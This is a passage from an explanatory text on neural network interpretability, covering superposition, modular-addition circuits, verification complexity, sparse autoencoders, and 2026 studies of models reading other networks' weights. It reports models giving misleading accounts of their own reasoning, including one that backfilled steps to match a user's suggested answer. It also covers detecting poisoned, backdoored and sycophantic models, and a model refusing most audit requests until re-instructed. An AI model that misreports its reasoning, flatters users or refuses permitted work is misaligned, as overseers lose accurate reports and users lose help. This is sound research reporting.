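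Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference that arises when only one of two features is present from interference that arises when both are. If each feature has a small probability p of being present, independently of the others, the first kind occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to p and the second with a frequency roughly proportional to p². If each of our three features appears in 1% of inputs, exactly one is present in about 2.9% of inputs and two or more in about 0.03%, so the errors in the last two rows of the table hardly matter.

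Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to test whether they learn to do this on their own. One network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle in our example.

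The value of a single unit in such a network is ambiguous. In the triangle, a value of −0.5 in the first position can mean that feature 2 is present or that feature 3 is. The statistics of the training data, which the source code doesn't contain, also influence which features share a unit. In the experiments, features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to get separate dimensions.

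A two-dimensional space can fit few directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other, but that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with thousands of units could therefore hold far more features than it has units, with only slight interference between most pairs of features.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are common in these models, but Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that such neurons can also arise when there are enough units for every feature. Tools that split a network's activity into separate features have recovered millions of them, many easier to interpret than neurons, but these tools can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.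 Some features don't seem to be single directions. The finding that has held up best is that the single neuron is often the wrong unit to study.

### An algorithm that nobody wrote

Specialists who have found the right units must still work out what the network does with them. One of the best-understood examples is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock: 100 + 50 = 150, which is one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. During training, the network saw the correct answers to 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. It has more than 200,000 weights, many more numbers than a complete table of the answers would need.

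The source code describes a general-purpose transformer and a general-purpose training procedure. It contains no method for modular addition, and certainly no trigonometry. But Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotating around circles:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This places the 113 numbers around a circle.
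2. It combines them with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It does this for five values of k, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results to get the score of c. The candidate with the highest score is the answer.

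For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the difference a+b−c is 113. Multiplied by w, this is a whole number of full turns, so the cosine is at its maximum of 1 for every k. For any other c it is lower, but sometimes only slightly. The wrong answer 45 is eight steps from 37, and with k = 14 eight steps make almost exactly one turn, because 8 × 14 = 112, so 45 scores 0.998. This is why the network needs several circles. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, while 45 scores about 1.4 and 38 scores about −2.

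Nanda and colleagues checked this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in all the network's scores. When they replaced the actual scores with this sum, the error on unseen pairs, already tiny, fell to about a fifth of its previous value. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others improved it a little. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result.

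Early in training, the network memorised its training examples and failed on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The weights show that the circular algorithm had been forming gradually alongside the memorised answers, and that accuracy jumped later, as training removed those answers. For a while, the weights therefore contained two ways of doing the task, and the better one barely affected the test results.

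The researchers knew the task and could guess which mathematics would describe it, which helped a great deal. They found the circles with a Fourier transform, a standard tool that breaks a sequence of numbers into waves. An equally orderly network can look disordered when analysed with the wrong tool. Earlier analyses of networks that had learned to multiply modulo 113 found waves of every frequency, which suggested that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent disorder to the choice of transform. The earlier analyses used the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition, but a version made for multiplication reveals a few clean frequencies.

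The network multiplies the way a slide rule does, by using logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. A network that has learned these exponents can multiply by adding rotations around a circle. The weights could be inspected all along, but they made sense only to someone who thought to look at them this way. For a task such as predicting which posts people will like, nobody knows in advance which mathematics to try.

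### Clock and pizza

Decoding one network does not always explain others trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition modulo 59. Standard transformers learned the algorithm just described, which the researchers call the clock, but networks with a small change to that design learned another, which they call the pizza.

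An ordinary clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, shows the difference between the two algorithms. The clock algorithm adds the angle of 6 to the angle of 8, which gives the angle of 2. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line from 8 to 6, which lies in the direction of 7. Some other pairs that sum to 2, such as 11 and 3, have their midpoint in the opposite direction, towards 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

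The method has a weak spot. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This shows in the formulas for the scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor shrinks the score when the inputs lie far apart on the circle. On the clock face, it is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but only 0.26 for 1 and 6. Networks compensate by using several circles, with different pairs far apart on each. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with all six.

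The change that produced the pizza was to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each piece of the input contributes to the result. Attention lets a network multiply quantities computed from a and b, which the clock needs. If attention is fixed at a constant value, the network has to rely on its ReLU units, which can easily compute absolute values, and these are enough for the pizza. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, which came at a higher strength in wider networks. All the networks were 100% accurate, so nobody could have told the algorithms apart by their answers.

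Most of the networks used neither. Only about 34% of the accurate one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with about 6% of the accurate four-layer networks. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks used for later study.

A researcher who tests only one hypothesis can also easily mistake one algorithm for the other, because the wrong formula can still fit fairly well. In a pizza network reduced to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated the comparison with artificial data and found that the building blocks of each algorithm account for 81% of the other's scores.

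### One algorithm or two?

Later work has questioned whether the two algorithms are different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number by its remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 4 when divided by 5. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but each frequency in the network still sorts the possible answers into overlapping groups, and only the correct answer belongs to the right group for every frequency. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed grows only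 with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks follow this pattern.

They compare the clock and the pizza to two implementations of one search procedure that store their data differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs naturally. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published, and examined the values entering the first layer of hidden units. In both networks, the values for a given frequency lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts.

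The question isn't settled. *Grokking Can Be Steered* applied a test devised by Zhong and colleagues to new networks that add modulo 31. The test measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. The published clock had scored 0.85 and the published pizza 0.17. The new networks all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, which makes them clocks by this test. The two studies may not contradict each other, because one examines the values entering the first hidden layer and the other examines the final scores.

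The difference between the clock and the pizza matters once somebody alters the network, though not to someone who only wants correct sums. When Zhong and colleagues cut each network down to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

This network is about as easy a case as one could find. It is tiny, its task has an exact mathematical description, and several teams have studied it for years. The teams agree on the waves and the general shape of the final scores, but still dispute what happens in between. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues described their network as fully reverse-engineered, but McCracken and colleagues have since revised that account of what the first layer of neurons computes.

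Barez and colleagues distinguish between weak convergence, in which networks trained on similar tasks might arrive at similar algorithms, and strong convergence, in which they might also arrive at similar internal representations. There is better evidence for weak convergence. If networks converge only weakly, even a complete account of one may not apply to another. Larger models show some signs of recurring algorithms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit for general addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. It also warns that researchers who speak of "the" circuit or "the" feature often mean a group of internal representations with slightly different contents.

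### The cost of exact answers

The modular-addition network has so few inputs that a computer can check them all in moments. For larger networks, it would be useful to have a program that reads the weights and answers any question about the network's behaviour with certainty, but results from computer science limit what such a program could do.

The best-known result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it prints the number 7 at some point". No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. If a procedure could, we could also use it to decide whether any program P finishes. For example, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if P finishes, so deciding whether it prints 7 would also decide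 whether P finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to a fixed, finite neural network, though people sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can understand neural networks. Such a network always finishes after the same number of steps, and it has finitely many possible inputs because computers store numbers with limited precision, so anyone with enough time could try them all. The theorem also only rules out a method that works for every program, and people have proved many individual programs correct. It comes closer to applying to an assistant that can write and run its own programs, at least if we imagine it with unlimited memory.

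For a fixed network, the problem is the amount of computation needed to work out its behaviour. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Specialists might avoid trying them one by one if they could find a method that uses the weights instead.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of ReLU units maps some input in a given range to an output in another given range. A proposed input is easy to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. A method that was always fast would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

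A simplified version of the argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has many conditions such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each condition its own hidden unit. For this one the unit is

max(0, x3 − x1 − x2)

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Let the output be minus the sum of all the units. The output can reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that could always answer quickly whether the network ever outputs 0 would solve all such puzzles quickly. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. For inputs that can also take values between 0 and 1, the proof needs some extra units.

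Every unit in this network has an obvious meaning, because it checks one condition that we could write next to it. The network has no superposition and uses no strange algorithms. Someone can therefore understand each part of a network perfectly and still not know whether the network ever produces a certain output.

In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

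Finding circuits is hard as well. Much of the work that Barez and colleagues survey looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a given behaviour. A layer of 512 units has about 10^154 subsets, too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for simple layered networks, and that several remain so even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Some less ambitious searches are fast. One finds a circuit that is sufficient for the behaviour and identifies one unit that the circuit needs, but the circuit may be much larger than necessary.

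All these results describe the worst case. Unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong, no method will be both exact and fast for every network, but the results don't show that the networks people train are among the difficult ones. Chip designers routinely solve logic puzzles with huge numbers of variables, even though the general problem is the standard example of NP-completeness. They can do this because the puzzles that come up in their work have structure that programs can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too, as the modular-addition network does.

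In the same paper as their proof, Katz and colleagues applied their method to networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved that several of these networks always satisfy certain safety conditions, and in one case they found an input that violated the condition. Some of the checks took hours, and a few ran out of time. Later programs can handle much larger networks, but none close to the size of a full-scale chat assistant.

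Even if verification is hard in the worst case, testing can still give probable answers, though it has limits of its own. Even with a faster verifier, somebody would still have to state exactly what it should verify. This was possible for the aircraft because the networks have five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other plane, and five outputs, one for each manoeuvre. Nobody knows how to write a requirement such as "gives sound medical advice" as a range of numbers in the same way.

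## How much of a trained network can be decoded today?

Researchers have decoded a few tiny networks almost completely, such as one that adds numbers modulo 113. In a full-size language model, they can find millions of features and trace how some of them lead to a particular answer, but much of the computation remains unexplained. Since 2024, researchers have mostly worked by splitting the network's activity into features, tracing how the features affect one another, and changing some of them to see whether the output changes as predicted. A different approach, in which a large language model reads the weights of a small network directly, attracted attention in November 2026.

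### Finding the features

The usual tool for the first step is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the list of numbers x from one layer, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, E·x + c)

x̂ = D·f

E and D are tables of weights, c is a list of constants, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of them to make the following sum small:

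|x − x̂|² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises the use of features, and researchers choose λ to set how heavily. Without the second part, many different lists of strengths would do equally well. For example, in the triangle of three directions from the discussion of superposition, feature 1 at strength 1 rebuilds the stored point (1, 0) exactly, but so does feature 1 at strength 2 together with features 2 and 3 at strength 1 each. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the first has the smaller penalty. The penalty also distorts the result a little, and with λ = 0.1 the best strength for feature 1 is 0.95 instead of 1.

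Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages in which it is most active. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was highly active in text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity, which left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

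Nobody can label millions of features by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from it and comparing the prediction with the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1, partly because neurons are often the wrong unit to explain. Automatic labels for autoencoder features tend to be better.

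### Tracing a mechanism

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network but not the step that produced it. A transcoder is trained in almost the same way, but it receives a layer's input and is trained to reproduce that layer's output. Researchers can then put the transcoder in the layer's place and follow the computation through its features.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their transcoder had 30 million features, each of which read from one layer and could contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt they drew an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs, and whose arrows show how much one point contributes to another. They fixed the model's attention patterns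 at the values computed for that prompt, so a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a constant. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a link of 0.3 adds 0.6 to its target. They added whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce to the graph as an unexplained error. The graph also does not show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the model with the transcoder in it, and the original model might work differently, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the account on the original. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which would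 not be expected if the model had only associated Dallas with Austin.

### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds small numbers along two paths at once. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92. The other handles only the last digits, and one of its features responds specifically to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, which must give a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit features were also active in text unrelated to arithmetic exercises, such as where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

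Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in schools. They found no such procedure in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but developed a separate way of doing the sums during training.

In another example, the researchers gave the model a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, and told it that the user had got 4. The model's written steps included an invented value for the cosine. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the 4, choosing a value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. A reader could not have known this from the written steps. A model's account of its own reasoning can be correct, but confirming that requires other evidence.

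The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

Anthropic's later work has produced more material than anyone can read. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. The term "global workspace" comes from psychology, where it means a shared store of information that many mental processes can use and that a person can report. The paper's method, J-Lens, puts a model's internal activity into words. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) remark that J-Lens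 generates more text about the model's workings than the model writes. They suggest leaving the repetitive part of the inspection to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

### Astra and the raw weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, can tell what a small network was trained to do from its raw weights. In one test, the researchers gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text. Without any tools, Astra identified the game as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and gave its confidence as 99%.

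*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeats the study with another model and lists the results of all eight original experiments. Astra named each of the four games the researchers tried, without a list to choose from. It also identified which of three image generators, with 23,824 weights each, drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles. It got the boundaries of the shapes right but drew them as outlines, while the networks produce filled shapes.

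Larger models were harder to decode. The researchers gave Astra three small language models with about 7.2 million weights each, after removing the parts that turn characters into numbers and back. Astra, which could run code, identified the training text of all three (Python code, Japanese in Roman letters and English) and listed exactly the attention components that copy earlier text. The researchers also gave it pairs of models made from Google's Gemma 3, with 270 million weights. One model in each pair was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. From the weights alone, Astra picked the wrong model in all four attempts, although random guessing would be right about half the time. When it could look at the models' attention patterns on prompts it had written, it got all three pairs right.

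The result that drew the most notice was Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight language model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Astra could run the model on a limited number of practice problems but could not train it. Astra changed 131,072 of the model's weights (0.016%), and the model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs but points out that the eight experiments are not equally strong, because some rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers. The headline also covers both what a model can read from weights without tools and what it can find out by running code. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, separates the two and cites Matthew Honnibal, a programmer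 who called the post misleading for combining them.

### What a game network's first layer shows

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute showed the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and both models named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

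However, most of the answer is easy to see in the weights. The network receives five 10 × 10 grids of the game board, one for each kind of object, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each of these 500 inputs connects to 32 units, so the first layer has 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. If an object never appears in some cell, training never changes the weights for that input and they stay small. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to calculate the size of the weights for every cell, then plotted them. The plots clearly show the paddle's row at the bottom of the Breakout board and the maze in Pac-Man. He thinks a person could name at least three of the four games from the plots without their titles.

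To test whether Astra reads more than this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits moles that pop up from nine holes. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action that hits them. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling on a spaceship. Astra's description of the layout was nearly right, but in every run it missed that the ship fires the bullets and called the game Frogger. It did better in one run on the third game, which has a shooter confined to the middle row. It inferred that "up" and "down" probably fire shots, because they have strong weights but never move the player.

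To remove any spatial layout from the input, Kundu trained networks to play Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory. He gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts. Claude may have been helped by published lists of which byte stores which object's position. It did worse on questions about training data. When Kundu repeated the test with the three small language models, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the models had learned from English. When the weights did not settle the question, Claude gave the answer that was most likely before it saw them.

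Willison's result with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, also looks weaker after more trials. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, the model named the right game in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled. So it does extract some information from the weights, but a single run could easily give the wrong impression either way.

### Networks that began as programs

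Some networks are much easier to decode than their size suggests. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write weights for game-playing networks from scratch, and Goworek and colleagues examined the one that plays Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two units detect the ball's direction, four others compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were separately asked to translate this network into an ordinary program. They could analyse the weights with code but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks. Each model took a few minutes to produce this essentially complete decoding.

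The network was easy to translate because Astra had built it from a strategy that fits into a short program. A network of the same shape that learns from experience uses nearly all of its weights, most of which are small. Astra cannot write a good network for a task that has no short program. When asked for one that recognises handwritten digits, it produced networks that got 50% right on average. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and ordinary training gets 97%.

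### Finding a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues proposed that AI agents might audit models without running them. People have most reason to want this when they suspect that running a model is dangerous, or that the model would behave well under test. Goworek and colleagues tried it on pairs of small language models with 190 million weights. They had trained one model in each pair to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run code.

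When the poisoned examples were spread through the whole of training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all ten runs. It based this on the weights for a few very rare tokens, which had clearly changed during training in the poisoned model but still looked untouched in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but the gibberish output probably caused the changes, since it was drawn from the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. When the poisoning came only at the end of training, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which is not good evidence that it did better than guessing.

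A harder test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra could tell an adapter that made a model lie or run scams from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases, but it did no better than chance with adapters that contained a hidden trigger. In none of these tests did it find a trigger or correctly describe what a bad model would do. An auditor could use such a reading to decide which of two models to examine first, but not to decide what to look for.

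Kundu got a better result on sycophancy. He trained his own pairs of Gemma models, and Claude Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic one from the weights in all six runs. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64. The two studies show that Astra's failure was not a fixed limit, but they don't show which of the two AI models reads weights better, because Kundu didn't use the original models and he supplied the vocabulary and the table that turns tokens into numbers.

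### Does a repair prove understanding?

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, looked at what Astra's repair of the Qwen model changes. It affects a group of neurons in each of two layers. If W is the table of weights through which these neurons write their output, and u is a direction of length 1 that Astra associated with looping, then the new table is

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Subtracting uuᵀW once would remove the neurons' output along u. Subtracting it six times multiplies that output by 1 − 6 = −5, so the edit reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong rather than removing a fault.

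Syed also tried ordinary training on very few weights, using the model's own correct answers as data. When answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, changing 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0%, while Astra's edit scored about 19%. At the original limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1%, Syed's best edit scored 46.7%, and a combination of the two scored 62.2%. Syed's edits are in different layers from Astra's and point in almost unrelated directions.

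Claude Opus 5.5 found another repair in Kundu's study, a change to the model's final stage that scored up to 58.1%. Part of the change makes the choice of the next token more random, and that part alone scored about 21%.

There are at least three different ways to stop the loops, so a successful repair does not show that its author found the cause. Astra compared texts that loop with texts that don't, found the weights responsible for the difference and cut them back, which Goedecke describes as what a competent human researcher would have done. That is a useful skill, but it requires much less than explaining how the model does mathematics.

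### Access to weights or the ability to calculate?

The clearest test so far comes from Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*. They invented patients with a type of bleeding around the brain and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. In most of the data they planted one relationship that used made-up laboratory values, so that medical knowledge would be of no help in finding it. In one version, the risk began to rise when the third value passed 6:

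added log-odds = 0.9 × max(0, value 3 − 6)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of dying, which are the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. A patient with a value of 9 has 2.7 added to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of dying by about 15. In another version, the risk rose only if two values were both high. Some networks contained no planted relationship at all.

Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the formula gave it the right direction and at least half its real strength. They tested Astra under three conditions: with the weights in its prompt and no tools, with a calculation tool that held the weights, and with the same tool but the weights hidden, so that Astra could only submit patient data and see the predictions.

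| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2,817 (three hidden layers) | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 3,457 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | Not tested |
| 38,401 | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

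Without tools, reading a network's weights was reliable at 353 weights but not at 3,457, where repeated runs on the same network often disagreed widely. With the calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, and it never reported one in the 21 runs on networks that had none. Hiding the weights made no measurable difference.

Astra could not do all the arithmetic unaided, so it worked out how the prediction changes near one average patient and extended that in a straight line. The slope was correct, but the failures arose because a straight line gives each of the two laboratory values a separate effect and misses that both have to be high.

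Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two tiny networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not the function. Astra still found the same relationships at the same strengths, so where it succeeded, it was decoding the function rather than relying on surface patterns in the weights. At this size, the obstacle was the amount of calculation, not the symmetries that make weights look meaningless.

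A second task resembled a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, as would happen if their families had taken them home to die. With the calculator, Astra identified this group in all six runs, including three in which it didn't have the weights. A short script that searched combinations of characteristics found nearly the same group in under a second, but with an age limit of 70 instead of 65. The script's designers knew what kind of group they had hidden, while Astra had to plan the search itself.

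The wording of Liu and Yang's instructions also affected the results. With a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, usually on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After they added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible reading and carry on, it declined none of 24. Researchers who used only the first instruction might have concluded that the model was incapable of these tasks.

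Weights can still be useful. These networks have at most 20 inputs and respond smoothly, so testing them on a few thousand well-chosen patients reveals nearly everything they do. No such sample covers the possible prompts of a language model, and sampling is likely to miss a hidden keyword. Liu and Yang also mention a study of small radiotherapy networks in which a model that could send only a limited number of queries, without a calculator, did worse than one that read the weights. They conclude that the amount of calculation and the number of queries allowed determine the result.

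Astra with a calculator can be seen as part of an older line of work on agents that explain systems by experimenting on them. A benchmark called FIND gives an agent an artificial function whose true description is known, and lets it try inputs. The agents worked out much of the overall structure but often missed local details. MAIA, a similar agent, runs experiments on the parts of image-recognition models. Astra did recover local details in the clinical networks, but this may be due as much to the simplicity of those networks as to progress since FIND.

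### The gap in size

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights. That is 26 million times as many as the largest network in Liu and Yang's tests and almost 300 million times as many as the network that Astra could no longer read reliably without tools. OpenAI does not publish Astra's size. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes the models in the original study as thousands of times smaller than Astra. That is about right for the repaired Qwen model, but the game networks are far smaller.

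Large language models differ from game networks in more than size. A game network's inputs are cells on a board and its outputs are moves, but the middle layers of a large language model have no such labels, so researchers have to find the features before they can ask what the weights between them do. Fazl Barez, whose survey of this research appeared above, told the newspaper that Astra's ability probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people. If he is right, agents will apply known methods quickly but help less where no method exists yet.

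### Full decoding or partial tools

Researchers disagree about what to aim for. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, and his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards tools that measurably help with particular problems. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the aim of understanding networks fully.

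The pragmatists' approach has produced results. Nanda's team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages, and compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe did better, including on kinds of message it had not been trained on. It also needed far fewer resources and no account of how the model works. Every version of the Qwen repair likewise stopped the loops without explaining the model's mathematics. Full decoding has been slow even under ideal conditions. Specialists still dispute how a network adds two numbers modulo 59. After two years of rapid progress, attribution graphs gave insight on a quarter of prompts. A complete description of a trillion weights might be too long for anyone to use.

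Supporters of full decoding argue that a partial tool finds only what somebody thought to look for. A probe for harmful intent, for example, needs labelled examples of harmful intent. Poisoned models worry them because nobody can collect examples of a trigger without knowing that it exists, and a tool that flags a model as odd does not identify the trigger. A full account of the network would have to include it. A full account would also be easier to test than a partial one, since researchers could delete everything it leaves out and see whether the network still behaves the same. The decoded Breakout network meets that standard. Supporters add that agents may soon do in minutes what takes a person hours, and that developers could train networks to be simpler.

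The disagreement depends largely on whether the behaviour people care about in large models has a short description. The Breakout network's behaviour had one because Astra designed it that way, and the modular-addition network's had one because the task is simple. Giving sound medical advice or writing good prose may have no description much shorter than the weights. In that case, a full decoding would be as hard to understand as the weights themselves.

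For anyone who must make a decision about a system now, the partial tools are a better choice than full decoding. They answer some narrow questions well, and their error rates can be measured. The case for full decoding is strongest as a research aim. Nobody has yet shown that researchers with no prior knowledge of a hidden trigger in a large language model can find it by examining the network's internals and state what it does. Such a demonstration would considerably strengthen the case for full decoding.

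## Why does a system's behaviour change once people use it?

Even if specialists understood a chat assistant's model well enough to work out its response to any input, they would not know which inputs it will receive. Once people use a system, its inputs depend partly on what it has already done. Developers also retrain systems on data from users, which changes the weights. Even the arithmetic behind a reply can depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

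### Predictions that change their own data

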